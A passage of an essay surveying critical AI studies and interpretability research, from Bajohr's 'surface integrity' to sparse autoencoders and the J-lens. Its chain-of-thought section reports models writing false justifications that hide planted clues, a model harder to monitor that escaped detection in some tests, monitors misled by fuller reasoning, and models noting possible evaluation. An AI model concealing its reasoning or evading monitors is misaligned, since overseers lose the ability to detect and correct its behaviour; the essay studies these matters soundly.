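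In software, a stack is a set of layers, each depending on the one below. In the stack casuistry, the critic sees a bad result at the top and infers a fault in the algorithm underneath. Offert and Dhaliwal associate this reasoning with the criticism of algorithms that began in the early 2010s, and their most prominent example is *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Umoja Noble's book about search engines. They accept that the problems she describes are structural, since other kinds of research confirm it, but they question inferring this from a particular search result. They argue that such an inference is valid only for deterministic systems, in which the same input always leads to the same output.

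This goes too far. A slot machine pays out at random, but someone who records enough games can still calculate how much it keeps. Similarly, repeated searches from different accounts and places can establish that a search engine tends to return demeaning results for certain groups, though not which layer is responsible.

Offert and Dhaliwal would therefore replace the stack with the pipeline, a term that engineers also use. Data from many sources flow into training, several models may pass their results to one another, and the company can change one part while the rest keeps running. In the example of the short story, the software may combine the user's question with hidden instructions from the company and web pages from a search. The model then replies, and another program may check the reply before the user sees it. If one of the web pages described the film, the model may have summarised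 that page correctly. To find out, the critic could switch off the web search, or paste the story into the prompt, and see whether the mistake becomes rarer.

They do not work through a case like this, and an ordinary pipeline is no less linear than a stack. The new term is useful mainly as a reminder to critics to ask what else helped produce the reply.

### The surface and the intuition gap

Bajohr agrees that one reply is not enough, and compares relying on it to judging whether a die is fair from a single throw. But he says that looking at samples can still be worthwhile, and that critics can learn from reading many outputs closely as well as from large benchmarks.

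He proposes "surface integrity" to balance the field's search for what is hidden. This is the principle that a model's texts and images have meanings and effects of their own, in addition to whatever they reveal about technology or society. He wants critics to give equal attention to the surface and what lies beneath it. One of his reasons is practical, since everybody encounters these texts and images, including people who don't share the politics of critical AI studies, so a critic who starts there has a larger audience.

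His other reason is what he calls the intuition gap. Engineers can describe every operation in a language model mathematically, but nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difficulty would remain even with a complete explanation. Bajohr takes the idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who worried that scientists calculate with symbols whose connection to experience they have forgotten, much as a schoolchild does long division without thinking of sharing anything out. Husserl wanted to restore the connection, but Bajohr prefers Hans Blumenberg's view that losing it is also a relief, because it lets people use techniques they can't picture.

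Engineers have the same gap, and they try to bridge it with pictures such as saliency maps. For the humanities, Bajohr suggests a "probabilistic intuition", which he compares to a surfer's feel for waves. A physicist can model waves with equations, while a surfer learns to anticipate them through long exposure, and neither kind of knowledge replaces the other. Scholars would develop this intuition for language models by reading outputs from many prompts and situations, and would also learn enough about the technology to avoid embarrassing errors.

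Such a reader comes to recognise a style, which is Bajohr's word for the unity a reader perceives across many outputs produced under the same settings. A reader can't see it in a single text, and a list of features such as sentence length or favourite adverbs doesn't fully describe it. Bajohr borrows the theorist Peli Grietzer's description of the members of such a series as "individually complex but collectively simple".

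He is aware of the difficulties. People usually think of style as an author's choice, which would imply that the model has intentions. A model can also write in many styles, and even a small change in the prompt may produce a different one, so it is unclear whether a model has a default style. A scholar who always writes long, polite prompts may therefore be learning only how the model responds to such prompts.

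### Worms and a novel

Bajohr's first case study is a blog post about a comic strip. In a 1978 instalment of *Nancy*, a boy called Sluggo is asked about his job at a fishing shop. He holds up a cup of bait and replies in a Bronx accent, "They pay me in woims." In December 2023, a Bluesky user, Mags Colvett, searched for the strip and found a long article titled "They Pay Me in Woims: The Truth about This Bizarre Form of Payment". The article did not identify "woims" as "worms". It suggested that the word might refer to work-life balance, a joke on Reddit or a spoonerism of "warm coins", and cited Umberto Eco on the ambiguity of poetic language.

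Bajohr calls this "referential drift". The word loses its connection to bait and keeps acquiring possible meanings, while the article discusses meaning at length without settling on one. He considers the article "slop", mass-produced AI text that mainly serves to attract visitors from search engines.

He then offers two explanations and gives neither priority. The technical one is that GPT-4o has a single token for "worms", whereas the software splits "woims" into "wo" and "ims", so the model has to compute a meaning from fragments and their context. He suggests that it then falls back on general talk about ambiguity, which is common in its training data. The economic explanation is that a website earns more from a longer article, because it contains more keywords and keeps readers scrolling past advertisements.

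Bajohr himself lists the problems with this example. He isn't certain that a model wrote the article, and he doesn't know which model it would have been or how much a person edited the text. The site has since changed the text. He also thinks most current models would connect "woims" with "worms", and that GPT-3 could probably have done so in 2022.

The last admission weakens the technical explanation, because if models that split unfamiliar words into fragments usually interpret this one correctly, the splitting alone can't cause the drift. A researcher could ask several models to explain the phrase a hundred times each, with and without a description of the strip, and count how often the answers mention worms. The economic explanation has a different weakness. As Bajohr notes, human writers produced empty articles for search engines long before language models did, so the drift may be a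 feature of the genre. A researcher could collect such articles from before and after the arrival of chatbots, remove the dates, and ask readers whether the central term ever acquires a definite meaning. If the older articles drifted just as often, referential drift would not be a sign of synthetic text.

The second case, whose author is not in doubt, is *(Berlin, Miami)*, a novel published in German in 2023. Bajohr produced it with GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, after training the model further on four German-language novels. He uses the novel to answer the literary scholar Angus Fletcher, who holds that computers can never narrate. Fletcher argues that stories depend on causes and that statistical systems only reproduce correlations, which don't add up to causes. Bajohr objects that Fletcher draws this conclusion from the technology without examining any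 text that a model has written.

*(Berlin, Miami)* has recurring characters, such as the mysterious "Jawling", as well as dialogue, chapter breaks and a plague of "Life Viruses". Events often follow one another without a reason, and some contradict earlier events. Bajohr describes this using the linguistic distinction between cohesion, which connects sentences through grammar, vocabulary and sound, and coherence, which connects the things they describe. "Anna missed the train. The train was blue, and blue was also the colour of her doubts" has plenty of cohesion but little coherence. He thinks a narrative makes coherence its organising principle, so that one event happens because of another. His novel has too much cohesion and too little coherence for that.

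He still refuses to call it a non-narrative, because readers supply the missing connections. As they read, they also learn what to expect from this particular text, and he imagines that probabilistic intuition develops this way. He calls the project artistic research, not a replicable experiment, and claims an intuition only for this text as a set of samples from this model.

The novel is an odd reply to Fletcher, because a text full of events without causes is what Fletcher's theory predicts. Bajohr defends it as a narrative by pointing to the reader's contribution, but readers can find a story in almost anything, including shuffled postcards. A coherent story from a model would be a better counterexample. The lack of coherence may also come from GPT-J, an early and fairly small model, or from the four novels, and a larger model might not share it.

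Bajohr's claim about narrative is harder to test than the description of the novel's style, but researchers could cut several chapters of *(Berlin, Miami)* into paragraphs, shuffle them, and ask readers to restore the order. They could do the same with chapters from the four training novels. If readers did much worse with *(Berlin, Miami)*, the result would support Bajohr. If they did almost as well, he would have underestimated the novel's coherence.

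Bajohr's general claim is that readers acquire a feeling for a system's style. If so, a reader who has spent weeks with one model should be able to tell its new texts from those another model writes from the same prompts. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two models writes each of twenty texts. A reader who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting fifteen or more right. Bajohr cites research by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that frequent users of ChatGPT are good at detecting AI-generated text, which suggests that such feelings can be accurate. He also warns against "folk forensics", in which people accuse a text of being synthetic because it contains dashes or bullet points. A blind test is a good way to distinguish an accurate feeling from folk forensics. It would not settle what the texts mean to their readers, and Bajohr's interpretations of their meaning would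 still need to be supported by argument.

### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many chatbots now write out a line of reasoning, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. Engineers call this text the chain of thought. The model generates its answer as a continuation of this text, so the written reasoning can influence the answer, whereas an explanation requested afterwards cannot.

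Engineers read a model's chain of thought to find out whether the model is doing something it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" because later changes in how companies build models could make the text less informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests of the text's clarity, coherence and faithfulness in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

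A literary scholar could judge clarity and coherence from the page, but it is harder to assess faithfulness, which means that the text reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps. If some of it bypasses the steps, the reasoning is unfaithful and the steps may be a rationalisation. A reader can check whether the steps contain enough to justify the answer, but not whether the model used them.

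Researchers can detect a shortcut by planting a clue in a question. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models test questions with clues to an answer and looked at cases in which the clue changed the response. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the clues pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the clue.

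Leaving out a clue is not a sure sign that an explanation is unfaithful. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a clue can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the clue test counted as faithful by other measures. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found frequent unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions without planted clues.

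### Which steps affect the answer?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in a chain of thought. They stopped the text at a given point, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original run. They then added the next step and counted again. The difference is the step's "advantage":

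advantage = share of matching answers with the step − share without it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup." This step had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to find a wrong sign. That step raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent. A reader would probably have considered the two remarks equally important.

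This is also a practical answer to the problem of n=1, because the researchers treat each passage as one of many the model could have continued. With only fifty continuations, a share near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers therefore looked for lasting jumps over a series of steps, and counted a step as consequential only if they were confident that it changed the share by more than 10 points.

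Such steps were rare. They made up about 2 per cent of all steps in the smallest model when its "thinking" mode, which produces longer reasoning, was off. Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models, acting as judges, could find these steps by reading. The judges did poorly without special training, and after training their success depended on whether the original answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the better judges ranked highest were consequential, about the most that noise in the measurements allowed. When the answer was right, the figure was between 8 and 16 per cent, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72.

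Part of the difference may come from an easy clue: a model often produces a wrong answer suddenly in the last step. Correct answers are more interesting because a consequential step in one is where the model found the solution, and readers of the text mostly can't identify that step.

Du and colleagues also used the method to test how a hint affects the reasoning. They took 100 accounts of everyday disputes in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint that the writer was not. The small model sided with the writer in 37 per cent of cases without the hint and 95 per cent with it. The share of responses containing any step that made a measurable difference to the verdict fell from 58 to 15 per cent.

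These results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, mainly on mathematics problems. The judges were language models, so human readers might do better or worse. A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If a model would work out a sum correctly every time, writing down the intermediate result doesn't raise its chance of answering correctly, but a different intermediate result might have made the answer wrong.

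### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

A monitor needs only enough information to notice that something is wrong, not a complete account of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors did better with a model's written reasoning than with its actions alone. It also found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

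Giving a monitor more text can also make it perform worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19 per cent of the violations. It missed 51 per cent when it also received the full reasoning. Exame, which reports the figures, notes that OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the decline. A persuasive justification may have misled the monitor, or the two related models may have had the same blind spots. Either way, the result is a reason for human readers to be wary of treating a well-argued text as evidence of what happened.

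On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and stated that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model was able to escape detection in some tests, mostly ones in which OpenAI had instructed it to do so. OpenAI had seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The company still said that the trend toward reasoning that is harder to monitor was serious, and that researchers need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

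OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one recent design change that lets a model compute for longer before it produces each token of its reasoning. This seems to make the model more capable but may leave less of the process in words.

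Outside critics are also limited by what the companies publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give third parties access to their models' reasoning and to report four indicators of its quality and usefulness. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

Even with full access, a critic's prompts may not show how the model behaves in normal use. In another OpenAI study, which Exame also describes, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, they did so in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes studied. A model may write this without behaving differently. But a critic's trick question is probably more like a test than like everyday work, so it would help to include some ordinary requests in the sample.

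Some researchers therefore compare the written reasoning with the model's activations. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates a model's internal states into representative words at different layers and points in the reasoning. Its hypothesis is that faithful and unfaithful reasoning take different paths through the network, even if the text looks equally convincing.

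## Sparse autoencoders: naming the features inside a language model

Anyone who runs an open language model can record its activations, but they come as long lists of numbers. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, produces 768 numbers for every token at every layer. A single number means little because each unit mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features, which researchers then try to name.

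### From activations to features

Researchers first choose a place in the model, such as layer 8, run the model on a large collection of text and record the activations there. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used 300 million tokens of web text for each GPT-2 autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions. Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself, and there are usually many more directions than numbers in the list. The GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 directions to 98,304. For every activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength f for each direction d, sets negative strengths to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum plus a constant b:

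x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the weights that compute the strengths so that this loss becomes as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The rest of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, an average of 35 to 44 directions were active at a time, regardless of dictionary size.

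Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4.1), that b is zero and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly from (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4.1. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5, which gives (3, 4) and misses by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the losses are

two directions: 0 + (0.1 × 7.1) = 0.71

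one direction: 0.01 + (0.1 × 5) = 0.51

Training favours the single direction, although it is less accurate.

Researchers test how much such errors matter by putting the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measuring how well it still predicts text. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary scored 0.915 and the largest 0.980, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance with the activations replaced by zeros and 1 is its performance with them unchanged.

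### Naming a feature

The autoencoder gives each feature only a number. To name a feature, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia shows these passages and the next words that the feature makes more or less likely. Nobody can read the passages for 98,304 features, so a language model often does this work. Leask and Bussmann's group gave GPT-4o-mini texts that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it for a description that fitted them all.

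Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly are about Einstein's violin, his letters and his patent for a refrigerator. The feature might stand for Einstein, for physicists or for anecdotes about famous people. A careful reader would check how strongly it responds to passages about Niels Bohr, Mozart's letters and the musicologist Alfred Einstein. The feature's name also tends to describe only its strongest responses. Weak responses are much harder to make sense of, and most lists of examples leave them out.

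A convincing name for a feature is, on its own, weak evidence about what a model has learned. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "how" in it.

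Intervening on a feature, by raising or lowering its strength, provides better evidence. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The name clearly fits what the feature can do, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation. Setting it to zero when the model processes text that mentions the bridge would be closer to normal use.

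Another 2025 study, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested whether the features are useful for detecting concepts in a model's activations under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. The features had no consistent advantage over simple classifiers trained on the raw activations. This weakens the case for autoencoders when researchers already know what to look for. Autoencoders are more attractive when researchers don't, because a classifier can only find the concept it was trained on.

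### Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

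"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a dictionary of features is complete by stitching, which means adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the error of the rebuilt activations. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already had something similar and is now counting it twice, so the new feature replaces the old one. As a shortcut, the paper treats a GPT-2 feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

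By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error in rebuilding activations rose from 2.70 to 3.29 where this feature was active, while the larger dictionary's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was missing something, and the same was true at each step up in size that they examined.

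This alone would only justify using larger dictionaries. Earlier work had found that features split as dictionaries grow. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, became three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Small and large dictionaries might therefore describe the same structure, with the larger ones adding detail.

However, some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features of a smaller one at once. This happens because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer active features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can give every combination its own feature, so only one is active. In the numerical example, if (1, 0) stands for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", the direction that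 training favoured stands for "blue square". The language model may have represented colour and shape separately, even though the autoencoder combined them because that lowered its loss.

To break such features down, the group trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It used 2,304 directions to rebuild 49,152 features, with about four for each feature. The Albert Einstein feature broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. The Android operating system feature broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, the group gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

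The same model had also written the descriptions, so this result mainly shows that the descriptions are consistent with each other. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variation among the features, so the "Einstein" feature may contain something that its parts don't. The evidence that features are not fixed units is still strong, because stitching doesn't depend on the descriptions, but it comes from two fairly small models and doesn't cover very large dictionaries.

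Leask and Bussmann's group advises researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. Nan Da raised a similar problem with topic models in literary studies, objecting that the topics change depending on how many the scholar asks for. A claim that a model "has a feature for Einstein" should name the dictionary in which the feature was found, and is safer if the feature also appears in other dictionaries.

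### A dictionary made of examples

Autoencoders are also expensive. The largest one that Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters has almost 5 billion parameters of its own. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, propose a cheaper method that doesn't learn directions at all. Its dictionary consists of activations that the model actually produced. (Patrick Leask, like Offert, takes part in AI Forensics.)

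ITDA rebuilds each new activation from the entries it already has. For the activation (3, 4.1), with the same three directions as entries, the program takes the dot product of the activation with each entry and gets 3, 4.1 and 5.08. It picks the entry with the largest result, (0.6, 0.8), and subtracts 5.08 times that entry, which leaves (−0.048, 0.036). It then repeats this on what is left, up to a fixed number of steps. If the remaining error is above a threshold, ITDA adds the activation itself as a new entry.

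ITDA needs about one million tokens instead of hundreds of millions. A GPT-2 dictionary took eight minutes on average, while an autoencoder took two to eight hours. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, when the largest model with published autoencoders had 27 billion. On two small models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the original type of autoencoder but worse than newer types, and on Gemma 2 it did much worse. The researchers don't recommend it as a general replacement for autoencoders.

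Each entry in the dictionary is the activation for one token in one text, so anyone can look up the passage it came from. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the entry for the token "surprising" responds to words of surprise and amazement. But another entry, taken from the token "a", responds most strongly to offers to help students with their homework. Its source passage was also about homework, and a reader can't tell from that passage whether the word or the subject matters. To find out, someone still has to collect the other passages the entry responds to and compare them. The researchers picked these examples by hand, and they warn that the labels can mislead.

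ITDA's references to texts also allow comparisons between models, because two dictionaries can contain the same token from the same passage. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed divided the number of shared entries by the total number of distinct entries across both dictionaries. The result was between 0.56 and 0.59 for copies of the same GPT-2 model trained from different random starting weights, and 0.46 or 0.47 for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The measure distinguishes the two sizes, but even models of identical design shared little more than half of their combined entries, so ITDA makes names easier to trace without making them canonical.

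### The words a model is ready to say

A newer method takes its names from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They change an activation in a middle layer very slightly and calculate how the final layer changes, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the effect over a thousand texts:

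J = average of (change in final activation ÷ change in middle activation)

Because activations are lists of numbers, J is a table of such ratios. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging reduces the influence of effects that appear in only a few texts. A change that raises the score of "fake" by 0.9 in one text and not at all in nine others has an average effect of 0.09, while one that raises it by 0.5 in all ten averages 0.5.

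When the researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model read forged search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", even when the answer mentioned no suspicion. This makes the lens useful for detecting reasoning that a model leaves out of its chain of thought.

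Their best evidence comes from replacing the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When questioned, the model then identified the language as French, the word for hello as "Bonjour" and the old currency as the franc. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The representation evidently affects how the model answers questions about the language but has hardly any effect on which language it writes.

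Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few J-lens directions can describe the J-space. It accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with harder reasoning. They concede that the lens misses concepts that take more than one token, that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and that the number of directions the definition allows is somewhat arbitrary. Changing that number changes what belongs to the J-space, much as changing the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes the features it finds.

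### What does the word "workspace" add?

The phrase "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness. Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read from. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later helped to develop a version based on networks of neurons, and Anthropic invited them to respond to the paper. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

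The engineers tested several properties that the theory attributes to a workspace. Information in it should be available for reports and reasoning, the system should be able to bring information in on request, and capacity should be limited. The J-lens selects representations that can be reported, so reportability can't count as a discovery here, but the other properties can. Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that they observe in brains. The engineers then added an experiment with ambiguous input, in which early layers represented both possibilities and the J-space quickly settled on one. In another added experiment, holding a concept in mind made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic, which suggests that capacity is limited.

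The comparison with the brain also has clear gaps. A language model has no obviously separate processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction for each token, whereas in the brain it circulates. The J-space shares its units with everything else in the network. It seems to hold about 25 concepts at once, though later analysis suggests these belong to roughly six ideas. Human working memory holds three or four items.

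Most of these experiments would still make sense if the J-space had a neutral name such as "the reportable part". The borrowed name "workspace" is a useful source of predictions, but it also brings in a disputed theory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. For Dehaene and Naccache, however, entering the workspace is becoming conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less", so accepting the word in their sense means accepting a good deal about machine consciousness. Even they urge caution, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. A reader with a different theory of consciousness could accept every measurement and still reject the name. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

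The general public is more likely to encounter the comparison with human thought than the measurements. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by describing thoughts in the reader's own mind, such as an image that pops up or a plan for a shopping trip. This introduction is easy to follow, but it encourages readers to imagine the J-space as a place where Claude has such thoughts.

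### What kind of explanation is this?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by four properties of the explanations it seeks. The explanations should be model-level, meaning they concern the network and not the larger system around it, which includes search tools and hidden instructions. They should be ontic, referring to things that really exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. They should be causal-mechanistic, following the process from input to output without gaps. They should also be falsifiable, so that an experiment could show them wrong.

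The claim that a feature responds to the word "how" is model-level and falsifiable, but not yet causal-mechanistic, because it doesn't describe what the network does with the feature. A dictionary of named features is closer to a list of parts than to an explanation of how they work together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the intermediate steps of an explanation match those of the network. Matching the network's answers is not enough, because two programs may both add numbers correctly, one by counting up and the other by working in columns. An account of column addition predicts the answers of both programs but describes only the second.

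They also adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent something: the activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to change the activations so that the network misrepresents the thing. Collecting passages about Einstein can show only that the first condition is met. The swap from Spanish to French meets all three, so it is more convincing than any list of examples.

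Leask and Bussmann's results make the ontic requirement hard to meet. If "blue square" exists in one dictionary and not in another, it is unclear whether it exists in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explanations depend on theory and purpose. An autoencoder is built on the assumption that features are sparse and additive, and someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone. The map analogy could reconcile this dependence with realism, because a coarse map and a fine one can both be accurate. But the analogy only works for features that split, not for those that merge, because a more detailed map never turns two villages into one.

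In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) focus less on single features than on how a whole network is organised. They criticise explainable AI for a "divide-and-conquer" strategy that explains one decision at a time. For example, CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map would highlight the label but not explain why it changed the classification. Researchers who examined the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which allowed them to predict the same mistake for other objects.

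Kästner and Crook recommend the methods of biology, in which researchers divide a system into functions, find the parts that perform them and then test whether the parts produce the behaviour together. Their main example is a group of units that detects curves in the image network InceptionV1. The researchers who studied these units first suspected that they might respond only to particular curved objects, but ruled this out by testing them with artificial curves in different colours. They then set the weights of a new network by hand according to their explanation, and it responded to curves much as the original did. This is a demanding test of an explanation, and a list of feature names is not enough to rebuild the part. But curve detection happens early in the network and is unusually simple, although it involves some 50,000 parameters.

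They argue that this functional understanding helps people predict what a system will do in new situations, which the European Union's AI Act requires of those who oversee high-risk systems. They admit that it is expensive and doesn't let people predict all of a model's effects in a particular social setting.

### A method and a community

Philosophers of science used the word "mechanism" long before engineers applied it to neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) cites William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as something that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Chris Olah, who led the work on curves, compares studying a network to working out the source code of a finished program.

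In practice, the word "mechanistic" also marks which group a researcher belongs to. In "Mechanistic?" (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word. The narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, while a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to one particular community or to the whole field of interpretability research.

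Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who draw on this history, describe how the mechanistic interpretability community formed. It began by studying image networks and published much of its early work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were developing their own ways to interpret language models. When the mechanistic group turned to language models too, NLP researchers accused it of rediscovering methods they already had. Members of the group replied that their detailed explanations went deeper. Probing, in which a simple classifier looks for information in a model's activations, is older than the community, but many people now call it mechanistic.

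A critic who searches only academic databases will miss much of this research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications on "interpretable machine learning" for 2024 in one database, but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". Some relevant work doesn't use the term, and some never appeared in a journal. A paper with "mechanistic" in its title also may not contain a causal test.

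Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of neural networks and propose a new, complementary physics called "learning mechanics". This would predict overall quantities, such as how performance changes during training, rather than name features. They also dispute that opacity is the main obstacle to a theory, because researchers can measure every weight and activation. The difficulty, they argue, is that so many of these interact.

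### Fazi and the limits of human concepts

The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues in "Beyond Human" (2021) that complexity may not be the only reason deep networks are hard to understand. A network forms its own features in training, and these need not take a form that people could represent to themselves. Explainable AI tries to present these abstractions in human terms. Fazi doubts that they have a common measure with human concepts and calls the two incommensurable, a term from the philosophy of science for theories whose concepts don't translate into each other. She therefore wants to consider what networks do as "algorithmic thought", without taking human thinking as the standard.

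Fazi uses similar vocabulary to Impett and Offert, but her argument is different. They claim that a vector space makes all media commensurable with one another. Her claim is about the relation between such a space and the people who try to understand it, and both claims could be true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the same possibility as a problem for engineers. They call a concept "alien" if a network depends on it and no explanation could make people understand it. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that hardly any important concepts are alien. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true, but they offer no argument for it. Kästner and Crook answer a similar worry by arguing that scientists often lack the right concepts at first and then invent them, as biologists have done many times.

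The experiments count against the strongest reading of Fazi, that a network's abstractions are completely inaccessible to humans. Engineers predicted what would happen if they replaced "Spanish" with "French", and they built a working copy of the curve detector by hand. Neither would be likely if the engineers' concepts were unrelated to the network's.

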